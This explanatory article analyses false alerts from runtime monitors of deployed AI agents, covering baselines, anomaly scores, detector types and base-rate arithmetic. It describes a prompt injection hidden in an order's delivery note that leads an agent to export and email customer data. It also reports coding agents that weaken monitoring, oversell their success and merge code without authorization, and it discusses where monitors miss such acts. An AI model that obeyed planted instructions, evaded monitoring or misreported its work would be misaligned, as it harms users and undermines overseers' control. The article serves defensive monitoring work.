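# Why runtime monitors of deployed AI agents raise false alerts

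## How a monitor turns an agent's tool log into an alert

An AI agent is a system in which a language model carries out a task by choosing and calling software tools, such as a mail client, an order database or a payment service. Organisations that deploy agents can log these calls and run a monitor over the log. The monitor raises an alert for a person to check when it detects a session in which the agent may have done harm, whether through an attack, a mistake or a runaway loop. Many of these alerts concern harmless sessions. They are called false alerts, or false positives, and each one takes an analyst time to check.

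The method comes from computer intrusion detection. Denning (1987) hypothesized that security violations show up as abnormal usage, and described a system that keeps statistical profiles of users' behavior and searches audit records for departures from them. Agent monitors apply the same idea to tool calls.

### One session in the log

In an invented example, an online shop runs a customer-support agent with twelve tools: `find_customer`, `list_orders`, `get_order`, `track_parcel`, `search_help`, `check_policy`, `issue_refund`, `change_address`, `send_email`, `open_ticket`, `hand_to_human` and `export_orders`. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken, and the agent makes six tool calls.

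| Call | Tool | Arguments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `find_customer` | email: m.ortiz@example.com | customer 4471 |
| 2 | `list_orders` | customer: 4471 | orders 88120, 90312 |
| 3 | `get_order` | order: 90312 | kettle, €38, delivered 3 days ago |
| 4 | `check_policy` | reason: damaged; days: 3 | refund allowed |
| 5 | `issue_refund` | order: 90312; amount: €38 | refund complete |
| 6 | `send_email` | to: m.ortiz@example.com; template: refund | sent |

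Each row records one tool call, with the tool's name, arguments and result. The six rows in order are the trace of the session. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for software logs, has fields for a tool call's arguments, its result and an identifier, so agents from different makers can write comparable records.

A monitor can use only the information available where the organisation collects the log. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) uses records from a gateway between the agent and its tools. A gateway captures the inputs, outputs and order of calls, but not the agent's prompts or reasoning, which an organisation may be unable to obtain for confidentiality reasons.

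Detectors also differ in which columns they read. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) tested some that read at most the tool names, the number of arguments and the length of the results, and others that read the full text. Call 6 would look the same to the first kind if the email had gone to a stranger.

### What a baseline contains

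Before it can compare sessions, the monitor reduces each trace to features, which are measurable properties such as the number of calls. The baseline is the stored description of normal behaviour in terms of those features. For the support agent it might record:

- tool frequencies: `find_customer` opens almost every session, `export_orders` appears about once a month;
- call order: `check_policy` comes before `issue_refund`;
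- arguments: most refunds are under €60;
- volume: a session has about six calls;
- timing: a few seconds pass between calls.

Research systems fill in this list differently. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) describes the last 20 calls by the share of each tool, the variety of arguments each tool received, and the mean, variance and shape of the distribution of gaps between calls. Liu and colleagues focus on the order and meaning of calls. Their method uses past normal traces to sort tools into levels, and tools on the same level can be called in any order. In their example of a clinic's triage agent, a trace breaks the order if the agent calls the orthopaedics tool before looking up the symptoms. A trace can also follow a familiar order but make no sense, as when a patient with foot pain is sent to the ear, nose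 and throat department. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes also logging the distance between numerical representations of the meaning of a request and of past benign requests, and whether a tool's result has unexpected fields or oversized strings.

An organisation must also decide whose behaviour the baseline describes. The shop could keep one for the support agent alone, one for all its customer-facing agents, or one for every agent in the company. A narrow baseline fits its agent closely but rests on little data, and a new agent starts with none. A wide baseline has plenty of data but mixes different jobs, so the monitor may not flag behaviour that is odd for the support agent if the warehouse agent does it daily. Hochberg, Jackson and colleagues had already faced this choice in *NADIR*, a misuse detector for the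 computer network at Los Alamos, and kept weekly profiles of both individual users and the whole network.

Shavit compared a baseline that starts afresh in each session with one built from the same user's earlier harmless sessions. Shavit assembled artificial test sessions from runs of AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office tasks while some tool results contain planted instructions, and assigned them to twelve invented users. When another person took over halfway through a session, and with the threshold set so that 5% of harmless calls raised an alert, the per-user baseline caught 24% of the intruder's calls and the per-session baseline caught 12%. When behaviour shifted gradually, the per-user baseline caught 13% and the per-session baseline 15%, with overlapping uncertainty intervals. The per-session baseline also needs 20 calls before it can score anything, so it would never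 start in the shop's six-call sessions.

### From features to a score and an alert

The anomaly score measures how far a trace or call departs from the baseline. A common choice, used in Shavit's behavioural detector, is the Mahalanobis distance. It measures each feature in standard deviations from its mean and then corrects for features that tend to move together.

Suppose the shop's baseline has three features: calls per session (mean 6, standard deviation 2), total refunded (mean €30, standard deviation €20) and average gap between calls (mean 4 seconds, standard deviation 1). The kettle session has 6 calls, a €38 refund and, say, an average gap of 5 seconds. These values are 0, 0.4 and 1 standard deviations from their means. If the features are uncorrelated, the distance is √(0² + 0.4² + 1²), or about 1.1.

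Now a café owner reports that an entire delivery arrived smashed. The agent makes 14 calls, refunds €190 and works at the usual pace. The deviations are 4, 8 and 0, so the distance is √80, about 8.9. Long sessions and large refunds probably go together, and the full formula accounts for that. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two features, the distance falls to 8.0.

The monitor raises an alert when the score reaches the threshold. If the shop has set the threshold at 4, the kettle session passes and the café session goes to an analyst. If the shop has only normal traces, it might choose the score that just 1% of past sessions exceeded, which fixes the rate of false alerts in advance if new sessions resemble the old ones. With labelled attacks, it can instead choose a threshold that catches a target share of them. The share caught in use may differ from that target, even when nothing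 has changed since training. Abbasi and colleagues set thresholds that caught 80% of the attacks in their training data. On new traces from the same benchmark, a logistic regression on tool counts and behavioural features caught 77%, and a neural network that takes the sequence of calls as input caught 68%.

Monitors also differ in when they check a session. Abbasi and colleagues score a session after it has finished, so a correct alert identifies a hijacked session too late to stop it. *TrajAD* (2026) describes a detector that checks a session while it runs and can halt it before the next step, so its alerts are based on a partial trace.

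### Four kinds of detector

The description so far assumes a detector that learns what normal behavior looks like. Products and papers also use "anomaly detection" for at least three other things.

A one-class detector, such as Shavit's per-user profile or the levels in *TraceAegis*, learns only from normal traces, so it needs no examples of attacks. This is anomaly detection in the strict sense, because the score measures only departure from recorded behaviour, not harm.

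A supervised detector learns from traces labelled harmless or harmful, and its score measures how closely a new trace resembles the harmful ones. *TrajAD* is supervised despite its name, which stands for trajectory anomaly detection, because its training set combines normal traces with traces that the researchers deliberately corrupted.

Fixed rules need no training. For example, the shop might forbid refunds above €100 without human approval. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* lists detectors of this type, including one for commands that search for private keys and one for running programs that hide data inside other files. A rule can also apply to a single task. Shavit has a language model write down, from the user's request, which tools the task needs, which argument values it fixes and in what order the steps must come. Plain code then checks every call against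 that plan. When planted instructions hijacked the agent mid-task, this check caught 76% of the malicious calls and flagged 5% of the harmless ones, while the behavioural profiles caught between 7% and 12% of the malicious calls. This is probably because one injected email hardly changes the statistics of a session of fifty calls, but it violates any plan that has no email step.

A judge monitor is a language model asked to decide whether an agent's actions are acceptable. AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta, gives the judge the user's request and the agent's steps so far, and asks whether the newest step serves some purpose other than the user's. If any step does, the monitor flags the whole session. Abbasi and colleagues ran it on AgentDrift, a benchmark of synthetic traces. With Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, it flagged 85% of attacked traces and 22% of harmless ones. With Claude Sonnet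 5.5, it flagged 87% and 31%. About a quarter of the harmless traces were hard negatives, meaning they resembled harmful ones, so the false alert rates on everyday traffic could be lower.

A judge monitor may flag something the agent does every day, and a supervised detector may not flag behavior that is entirely new. The false-alert rate of either is therefore weak evidence about the rate for a one-class detector.

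### A product that combines them

Google's Agent Anomaly Detection, in private preview as of September 2026, combines several of these methods, using an anomaly detector to select cases for a judge monitor. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview*, it analyses logs outside the agent's workflow, so it does not slow the agent. Statistical checks and small machine-learning models first pick out unusual sessions. A reasoning step then reviews those sessions and issues a verdict with a written explanation. A further analysis examines individual tool calls and the history of their parameters.

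To enrol, an agent must have live data, run on Google's Agent Runtime, and use version 1.2 or later of Google's Agent Development Kit for Python. The customer must turn on OpenTelemetry logging and tracing and include the content of prompts and responses in the records, which means storing the text of its users' conversations. It must also keep the logs in a US region and give Google's scanning accounts permission to read them.

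*Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives an example of what such a system looks for: a user asks an inventory agent to show 100 items at a time, and the agent calls its listing tool repeatedly until it has retrieved the entire catalogue. No call fails or breaks an explicit policy, but the pattern of use is unusual. Google's overview contains no error rates for any of the layers, so a customer would have to measure them on its own traffic.

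### Measuring the errors

Suppose the shop later establishes the truth about 1,000 sessions of its support agent.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful sessions | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless sessions | 49 | 931 | 980 |

Recall is the share of harmful sessions that the monitor flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless sessions that it flags, here 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of alerts that concern real harm, here 16 of 65, or about 25%. Prevalence is the share of all sessions that are harmful, here 2%. When prevalence falls, precision also falls, even if recall and FPR stay the same.

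A monitor's FPR is the share of harmless items it flags, which people confuse with the share of its alerts that are false. The shop's monitor has an FPR of 5%, but 75% of its alerts are false. An FPR is also hard to interpret without knowing whether it counts calls or tasks. On AgentDojo's attack-free runs, the strictest version of Shavit's plan check flagged 25% of harmless calls but 40% of harmless tasks, because one flagged call is enough to flag the whole task.

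All these figures are calculated at a single threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises a detector without choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful session gets a higher score than a random harmless one. If two harmful sessions score 3 and 9, and three harmless ones score 1, 2 and 5, the harmful session scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and perfect ranking gives 1.

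A monitor can have a good AUROC and still raise many false alerts. The logistic regression that Abbasi and colleagues tested reached an AUROC of 0.879 but flagged 19% of harmless traces at its training threshold. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) mentions a more extreme case, in which a supervised classifier built on 35,000 synthetic traces had a reported false positive rate of 66.7% on benign data.

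### Two events behind one label

The 49 false alerts in the shop's table may have little in common. One might be for a refund just like the one in the kettle session, flagged because the detector uses argument length as a feature and the customer's email address is unusually long. In that case, the detector would have misclassified something the agent does hundreds of times a week, and better features or a better baseline would correct the error.

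The café owner's session, by contrast, had fourteen calls and €190 in refunds, which is far from the shop's normal session, so its score of 8.0 is accurate. The mistake comes from reading "unusual" as "harmful". A more accurate one-class detector would still flag this session, and clearing it requires information that the score leaves out, such as a photograph of the smashed delivery.

The distinction depends on the kind of detector. A supervised detector or a judge monitor that flags the café session has made an error, because its output is meant to indicate harm. A one-class detector's output is not, although the person who receives the alert may not know that.

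Whether an alert is false also depends on what the organisation wants to catch. Liu and colleagues describe a triage tool that returns the psychiatry department for the input "cough". A security team would classify an alert about this as false because nobody attacked the system, but the clinic's staff would want to see it.

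## Why most alerts are false when harmful sessions are rare

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alerts when harmful sessions are rare. The shop's monitor flags 80% of harmful sessions and only 5% of harmless ones, but three quarters of its alerts are false. Of every 1,000 sessions, 20 are harmful and 980 are harmless, so the monitor raises 16 true alerts and 49 false ones. The same arithmetic applies to one-class detectors, supervised detectors, fixed rules and judge monitors, because it depends only on their error rates and the prevalence of harmful sessions.

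### From error rates to precision

Write π for prevalence, r for recall and f for the FPR. Out of N sessions, πN are harmful, and the monitor flags rπN of those. The other (1 − π)N are harmless, and the monitor flags f(1 − π)N of them. Dividing the true alerts by all alerts cancels N and gives the precision:

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

This is Bayes' rule, which turns the probability of an alert given harm into the probability of harm given an alert. For the shop it gives 0.016 / (0.016 + 0.049), or about 25%. Here is the same monitor, with the same recall of 80% and FPR of 5%, over 10,000 sessions at other prevalences:

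| Prevalence | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | 250 | 94% |
| 10% | 800 | 450 | 64% |
| 2% | 160 | 490 | 25% |
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 500 | 1.6% |

When fewer than 10% of sessions are harmful, the number of false alerts hardly changes as prevalence falls further. The monitor misjudges the same kinds of harmless session at 0.1% prevalence as at 2%, and almost as many of them, but it raises far fewer true alerts. If an analyst can check 12 alerts an hour, clearing the queue takes about 54 hours at 2% prevalence and 42 hours at 0.1%, but finding each real case takes an average of 20 minutes at 2% and more than five hours at 0.1%.

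Equivalently, the odds that an alert is true equal the odds that a session is harmful, π/(1 − π), multiplied by r/f. For the shop, r/f is 16, so odds of 1 to 49 before the alert become 16 to 49 after it. Lowering the FPR can improve precision more than raising recall can. Raising recall from 80% to its maximum of 100% would lift precision at 2% prevalence from 25% to 29%. Halving the FPR instead would lift precision to 40%, and the FPR could still fall further.

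Solving for f gives the highest FPR that a target precision p allows:

f = r × π/(1 − π) × (1 − p)/p

For at least half its alerts to be real, the shop needs a false positive rate of at most 1.6% if 2% of sessions are harmful, and at most 0.08% if 0.1% are. These limits apply to false alerts from all causes combined, including unusual but legitimate work, a poor baseline and a change of tools.

### Axelsson's calculation

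Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) applied this reasoning to computer security. The base-rate fallacy is the habit of judging a test by its accuracy while ignoring how rare the condition is. Axelsson's opening example is a medical test that gives the right answer for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill.

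For intrusion detection, Axelsson assumed a small installation that writes a million audit records a day and suffers two intrusions a day. An intrusion affects about ten records, so he treated ten records as one event, which gives 100,000 events a day. A detector that catches every intrusion needs an FPR of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If it catches only 70% of intrusions at that FPR, 58% of its alarms are real, so a large drop in recall reduces precision only a little. At an FPR of 1 in 1,000, the installation gets about 100 false alarms a day and at most two true ones. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate limits such a detector more than its ability to recognise intrusions does.

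Axelsson found no experiments in computer security on how many false alarms people will tolerate. He relied instead on research on operators of power stations, paper mills and similar plants, which seemed to indicate that most would lose faith in a device well before half its alarms were false. If analysts at the shop react similarly, they are likely to lose faith in a queue with 75% false alerts, even when they have time to read all of it.

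Axelsson also compared his requirement with published results and found that the anomaly detectors' false-alarm rates were at least ten times too high. A few other detectors came close to the required rate, including the best performer in a US military evaluation of detectors that search for known attack patterns. In an earlier version of the argument, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), he had doubted that even detectors with predefined rules could reach such a rate while catching half of the intrusions.

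The figure of 1 in 100,000 comes from guesses about one imaginary installation, and Axelsson called the probabilities subjective, so it is not a standard for agent monitors. A monitor that scores whole agent sessions at 2% prevalence can tolerate a much higher false positive rate (FPR). The same method still applies, and people may still be tempted to call an FPR "low" without saying what it is low compared with.

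Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, did the same calculation for network traffic. He considered a network that receives 2.5 terabytes a day and a detector that wrongly flags 0.37% of packets, which he regarded as close to the best rate then available. The detector would raise about 443,000 false alerts an hour. If each analyst handled 12 alerts an hour, the network would need about 37,000 analysts on every shift. Nobody would run a detector this way, and Erbacher notes that the problem is smaller when counted by network session instead of by packet, so his figures are meant to illustrate only the order of magnitude.

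He also found that researchers do not agree on what "false alarm rate" means. Some papers use it for the FPR, others for the share of alerts that are false, and several for the share of attacks the detector misses. The shop's monitor has a false alarm rate of 5%, 75% or 20% under these definitions, respectively. Accuracy, the share of all sessions that the monitor classifies correctly, can also mislead. The shop's monitor scores 94.7%, but a monitor that never raised an alert would score 98%. Erbacher rejects accuracy as a measure for intrusion detection because it counts each of the huge number of correctly ignored events as much as an attack.

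### How rare harm is among agent sessions

The share of alerts that are false depends on the prevalence of harmful sessions, which organisations seldom know. Abbasi and colleagues expect successful hijacks to be a small but unknown share of sessions. They calculate results for prevalences from 1% to 10%. They chose 1% as the lower end because of the size of their test set, not as an estimate of how often hijacks happen.

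*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* provides some evidence on other kinds of harm. It used judge models to examine 8,600 real transcripts of coding agents, some from a public dataset called SWE-chat and some from the researchers' own traffic. The judges found severe monitor evasion, where an agent weakens monitoring or review without the user's permission, in 1.9% of the SWE-chat sessions. They found severe overselling, where an agent makes misleading claims of success, in 1.8%. These figures make 2% a reasonable rate to use in calculations, but judges produce false positives too. If a judge wrongly flagged 1% of harmless sessions, those errors would account for about half of a measured rate of 1.9%.

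OpenAI's experience with its internal coding agents suggests that alerts can be much rarer. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the company ran a monitor for five months over tens of millions of agent trajectories. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the system, and no real conversation triggered the highest level. At most about one trajectory in 10,000 therefore raised an alert at those levels, so the FPR there cannot be much higher than that. The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, but its recall is harder to judge because employees can report only what they notice.

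### Agent detectors at a 2% attack rate

Published tests of agent detectors provide little evidence about how they perform when harmful sessions are rare. Abbasi and colleagues searched for papers up to September 2026 and audited eleven evaluations of detectors that look for compromised or anomalous behaviour in agent traces. The search was not a systematic review, so it may have missed some detectors. In test sets that mixed normal traces with attacks or anomalies, the attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the traces. None of the evaluations varied that share, and only four included a measure that does not depend on a chosen threshold. The shop's monitor would have a precision of 75% on a test set with 16% attacks and 99% on one with 86%.

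Abbasi and colleagues ran one set of detectors on two benchmarks to see what happens when attacks are rare. One benchmark, AgentDrift, contains 12,536 synthetic traces generated by Llama 3.3 70B, in which agents use 103 tools for email, banking, web, coding and medical tasks. Of these traces, 5,536 are attacked, 4,000 are ordinary harmless ones, 1,500 are hard negatives and 1,500 are failed attacks. The researchers trained on 8,775 traces and calculated the rare-attack results on 831 attacked and 825 harmless traces from the test split.

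The second benchmark, AgentDojo, supplied recorded runs by five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A run counted as harmful if the benchmark's own check showed that the attacker had reached the goal. After dropping runs with fewer than two tool calls, Abbasi and colleagues had 2,294 harmful runs and 392 harmless ones. GPT-4o, an old model, produced 81% of the harmful runs, so the collection mainly describes that model.

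The researchers trained only supervised detectors, not one-class ones. One logistic regression, a model that adds up weighted features to produce a probability, used ten behavioural features, such as the length of the trace and the variety of tools. Another combined those features with a count of calls to each tool. A small neural network called a gated recurrent unit (GRU) processed the tools in order, along with the ten features. Two other detectors used the content: a text classifier that weighted words and word pairs, and a model that converted each step into a numerical representation of its meaning. For comparison, the researchers also ran AlignmentCheck, a judge monitor they did not train.

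They fixed every threshold before looking at test data. For the trained detectors they aimed at 80% recall on the training data, and for the judge monitor they also kept its released decision rule. Choosing a threshold on the test set would have overstated the detectors' performance, since an organisation cannot tune its monitor on future sessions.

Half the test set is attacks, so to get results for a 2% attack rate, the researchers measured recall and FPR on the full set and put them into the formula above. This works because neither rate depends on how many sessions belong to the other class. Discarding attacked traces to reach 2% would have left only about 17 attacks alongside the 825 harmless traces. An earlier version of the study did discard traces, and the uncertainty interval for one detector was almost two and a half times as wide.

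These are the results on AgentDrift for four of the trained detectors:

| Supervised detector | AUROC | Recall | FPR | Precision at 2% | Alerts per 1,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, behaviour only | 0.830 | 0.795 | 0.284 | 0.054 | 294 |
| Logistic regression, behaviour and tool counts | 0.879 | 0.771 | 0.192 | 0.076 | 203 |
| GRU, order of calls and behaviour | 0.936 | 0.682 | 0.045 | 0.238 | 58 |
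| Text classifier | 0.999 | 0.763 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 15 |

In the second row, 20 of 1,000 sessions are harmful, and the detector flags 0.771 × 20 = 15.4 of them. It also flags 0.192 × 980 = 188.2 of the harmless sessions. The total is 203.6 alerts, which differs from 203 only because the published rates are rounded. Precision is therefore 15.4/203.6, or 0.076, and an analyst sees about 12 false alerts for every true one. At the same threshold, the detector's precision is about 0.80 on the test set, which is half harmful, and 0.004 when 0.1% of sessions are harmful.

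An AUROC of 0.879 sounds better than this because it compares one harmful session with one harmless session at a time. The harmful session scores lower in 12.1% of such pairs. At 2% prevalence, there are 49 harmless sessions for each harmful one, and on average about six of them (49 × 0.121) score higher than it does. At 0.1% prevalence, about 121 do, although the AUROC is still 0.879.

The GRU's AUROC is only moderately higher than the combined logistic regression's, but it raises 144 fewer false alerts per 1,000 sessions, which an analyst would notice at once. It also finds about two fewer hijacks. Part of the reduction in false alerts comes from where the threshold landed, since the GRU fell further short of its 80% recall target. A stricter threshold would also reduce the logistic regression's false alerts. Abbasi and colleagues therefore also averaged precision over all thresholds, weighting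 each by the recall it adds. At 2% prevalence, the logistic regression scores 0.232 on this measure and the GRU scores 0.382. Even so, more than three quarters of the GRU's alerts at the fixed threshold would be false.

The text classifier flagged none of the 825 harmless traces, but that does not prove its FPR is zero. When a detector makes no errors in n independent trials, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence, which here is roughly 0.4%. Abbasi and colleagues accordingly give 0.771 as the lower limit on precision at 2% prevalence. If only 0.1% of sessions were harmful, an FPR of 0.4% would reduce precision to about 16%. Showing that a detector meets Axelsson's rate of 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 harmless events without a false alarm. A more serious reason to distrust this classifier is that AgentDrift's harmless and attacked traces differ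 in wording in ways unrelated to hijacking.

The percentages also depend on the mix of harmless traces. In this test set, 27% of the harmless traces were hard negatives, and a different share would change the precision. The percentages apply only when the tools are familiar and the traces come from the benchmark used for training. Abbasi and colleagues found that some detectors had much higher FPRs with new tools, and that trained detectors lost all useful signal when moved from AgentDrift to AgentDojo.

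### How errors add up over a long session

So far each session has received one score. Many monitors instead check every call and raise an alert on the session as soon as one call looks wrong. If the monitor falsely flags a share a of harmless calls, and its errors on different calls are independent, the chance that it gets through a harmless session of n calls without an alert is (1 − a)^n. The chance of at least one false alert is therefore

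1 − (1 − a)^n

With a = 5% per call, the shop's six-call session has a 26% chance of a false alert. Shavit used the same rate to compare behavioural profiles on sessions that averaged about 51 calls. For 51 calls, the formula gives a 93% chance, and a session of 100 calls would almost certainly raise an alert. Such a monitor sends analysts the long sessions, whatever the agent did in them.

Errors on neighbouring calls are rarely independent. Shavit's profiles describe the last 20 calls, so two successive scores share 19 of them, and one odd stretch of work can keep the score high for some time. In a plan check, an agent that skips an early step can put several later steps out of order. False alerts therefore cluster, leaving more sessions with none than if errors were independent. In the extreme case, the monitor flags every call in 5% of sessions and no call in the others, so its false-alert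 rate is 5% per session as well as per call. Clustering does not change the average number of flagged calls, which is about 2.6 per 51-call session.

With Shavit's strictest plan check, false flags clustered in the same tasks. The check flagged 25% of harmless calls, and 40% of harmless tasks had at least one flag. AgentDojo runs are three to five calls long, so if the errors had been independent, 58% to 76% of harmless tasks would have had at least one.

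The effect was smaller in another test. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, Raghav (2026) studied a supervised detector that reads a model's internal activations, which ordinary tool logs do not contain, just before each output. In simulated workplaces, one agent pressed another for up to 20 rounds to reveal a secret, such as a deployment password. At a threshold that flagged 5% of calls in control episodes, where nobody asked for the secret, the detector caught 82% of the calls in which a Qwen3-32B agent leaked it. If false alarms had been independent across calls, about 69% of harmless episodes would have had at least one. Raghav observed 59%, so stopping the agent at the first alarm would still have interrupted most harmless episodes.

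A false positive rate (FPR) per call cannot be compared directly with a rate per session. A monitor with an FPR of 1% per call would flag at least one call in 40% of harmless sessions of 51 independent calls, so it could raise more false alerts than a monitor with an FPR of 5% per session. Converting between the two rates requires knowing how long the sessions are, how strongly false flags cluster within them, and what rule turns flagged calls into an alert. Axelsson faced a similar problem when he counted ten audit records as one event, and acknowledged that he had "somewhat skirted the issue".

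Prevalence also depends on whether we count sessions or calls. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 sessions contain a hijack, that each hijack consists of one malicious call, and that every session has 51 calls. Then 2% of sessions are harmful, but only 0.04% of calls are. One version of Shavit's plan check caught 76% of malicious calls and flagged 5% of harmless ones. At those rates, it would flag about 15 malicious calls and 2,550 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of the flagged calls would be malicious.

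An organisation can shorten the analyst's queue by merging all flags from one session into a single alert. Duplicates are common in security work. Erbacher cites a survey by the security company FireEye in which 64% of alerts were redundant. Merging saves the analyst from opening the same session several times, but a harmless session with any flag still produces an alert. Requiring several flagged calls before raising an alert prevents some of these false alerts. If errors are independent and occur on 5% of calls, requiring three flags would cut the share of harmless 51-call sessions with an alert from 93% to 47%, but it would also miss any hijack that consists of a single email.

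The alternative is to make the check on each call much stricter. At 2% prevalence and 80% recall, half the shop's alerts are real if 1.6% of harmless sessions raise false alerts. If one flag is enough for an alert and errors are independent, keeping to that rate requires an FPR of about 0.27% per call in six-call sessions. In 51-call sessions, it requires about 0.03%, or roughly one false flag in 3,000 harmless calls.

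## Why unusual behaviour is often legitimate

Anomaly detection works as a security tool only if harmful behaviour is rare and rare behaviour is usually harmful. Harmful behaviour does seem to be rare among agents. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports rates of about 2% for severe misbehaviour. But most rare behaviour may still be harmless, because there are so many harmless sessions that the small fraction of odd ones can outnumber all the attacks.

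Suppose the shop had a perfect one-class detector, which flagged every unusual session and no others. Suppose also that 80% of harmful sessions and 4% of harmless ones are unusual. Of 1,000 sessions, 20 of them harmful, the detector would flag 16 harmful sessions and 39 harmless ones, a precision of 29%. A longer training history would not help, because every score is already correct. The shop could raise its threshold above the café owner's score of 8.0, but the detector would then also miss every hijack that differs less from the baseline than the café session did.

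This problem arose first in network security. Most machine learning makes a closed-world assumption, under which anything unlike the examples of one class belongs to the other. As Abbasi and colleagues note, Sommer and Paxson (2010) argued in *Outside the Closed World* that this assumption does not hold for anomaly-based intrusion detection. New kinds of harmless traffic keep appearing, so a list of normal traffic is never complete. Sommer and Paxson also described a "semantic gap" between the detector's report that some activity is abnormal and the operator's need to know what the activity means and whether to act on it. Both depend partly on local policy, since a university may allow traffic that a company forbids.

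### One trace, two assignments

For agents, much of the missing meaning is in the assignment. Here is another invented trace from the shop's agent, which the shop's manager can also use:

| Call | Tool | Arguments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `list_orders` | from: 1 July; to: 30 September | 2,140 orders |
| 2 | `export_orders` | from: 1 July; to: 30 September | orders_q3.csv |
| 3 | `send_email` | to: hello@fern-surveys.example; attachment: orders_q3.csv | sent |

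An agent can make the same calls whether it is doing what its user asked or following an attacker's instruction. Suppose a shop's agent exports last quarter's orders and emails them to the firm that runs the shop's customer survey. The shop's manager may have asked it to send them. Or the manager may have asked only how many orders came in that quarter, and the agent followed a hidden instruction to export and email the list, which someone at the survey firm had put in the delivery note of an order.

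The shop's agent uses `export_orders` about once a month, so a one-class detector would probably flag both sessions. A detector that scores only these three rows must give both sessions the same score, so it will misclassify one of them. If nine out of ten such traces follow a genuine request, alerting on all of them produces nine false alerts for each true one, and alerting on none misses every theft. More logs would make the nine-in-ten estimate more accurate but would not show which traces are thefts.

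AgentDojo, the benchmark of office tasks, contains real pairs of this kind. Abbasi and colleagues took 392 harmless traces from it, and in 65 of them the user asked for one of the benchmark's injection tasks, which are the goals that an attacker tries to plant in other runs. The action is harmless in those 65 traces because the user wanted it.

To label calls in the same benchmark, Shavit needed an attack-free run of each task, which a deployed monitor does not have. A call counted as malicious only if it matched the attacker's goal, came after the agent had read the planted text, and did not occur with the same arguments in the attack-free run. Even so, some of the calls labelled malicious do the same thing as a step of the user's own task.

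A monitor that doesn't see an agent's assignment can also miss real harm. The severe cases in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* include agents merging code into a project's main branch without authorization. Merging is routine for a coding agent, so a detector that flags rare actions will probably miss it. The merges were harmful because nobody had authorized them, and a log of tool calls may not record authorization.

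An organisation with access to the user's request can store it beside the trace, but the request may not be enough to show whether an action is legitimate. If the manager writes "send the orders to Fern", the monitor also needs information about who Fern is. The AgentDrift benchmark therefore attaches a record of the user's identity, company and contacts to every trace. Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) say in *AgentDrift* that this context is the basis for distinguishing legitimate actions from attacker-directed ones. A company would have to keep such records current for its own staff, customers and suppliers, or the monitor would flag the first email to every new supplier.

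### Harmless traces that look like attacks

AgentDrift's hard negatives, which are unusual but legitimate sessions, show how much such sessions add to false alerts. Pinjari and Saint-Germain included them so that a detector has to distinguish real deviation from novelty.

Abbasi and colleagues broke down the errors of the supervised detector, a logistic regression that combines tool counts with behavioural features. At its training threshold, it flags 11.8% of ordinary harmless traces and 38.7% of hard negatives. Its training data included hard negatives labelled harmless, so a lack of such examples does not fully explain the errors. A legitimate export may match a theft on every feature that the detector measures.

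The detector's overall FPR is therefore an average that depends on the mix. If a share m of harmless sessions are hard negatives, then

FPR = (1 − m) × 0.118 + m × 0.387

In Abbasi and colleagues' test set, m was 27%. They calculated precision at 2% prevalence for this mix and for the two extremes. The rows for 10% and 50% follow from the same rates.

| Hard negatives among harmless sessions | FPR | Precision at 2% | False alerts per true alert |
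|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11.8% | 0.117 | 8 |
| 10% | 14.5% | 0.098 | 9 |
| 27% | 19.2% | 0.076 | 12 |
| 50% | 25.3% | 0.059 | 16 |
| 100% | 38.7% | 0.039 | 25 |

The uncertainty intervals for the two extremes, 0.097 to 0.145 and 0.034 to 0.047, are far apart. For this detector, replacing the test set's mix with hard negatives alone lowers precision as much as halving the prevalence from 2% to 1%. Two shops with the same monitor and the same rate of attacks could therefore have very different alert queues. An agent that only tracks parcels probably produces few hard negatives, while one that resets passwords, moves money or sends records to outside firms might produce them constantly. Those are also the jobs an organisation most wants to monitor.

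The simpler logistic regression and the neural network that processes calls in order also flagged hard negatives more often than ordinary harmless traces. These tests did not include a one-class detector, which might do worse on hard negatives if they are rare in its baseline, or better if the agent does such work every week.

AgentDrift's third kind of negative is the failed attack, in which a tool result contains a planted instruction and the agent refuses to follow it. The combined logistic regression flags 21.8% of these traces, nearly twice its rate on ordinary traces, and Pinjari and Saint-Germain found a similar ratio with a baseline of their own. Such an alert is false if it is meant to report harm by the agent, but a security team may want to know that someone is planting instructions in its order notes. If the monitor halts sessions automatically, it also stops an agent that has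 just behaved correctly. Pinjari and Saint-Germain recommend separate false-positive rates for ordinary traces, hard negatives and failed attacks, because detectors misclassify each for a different reason.

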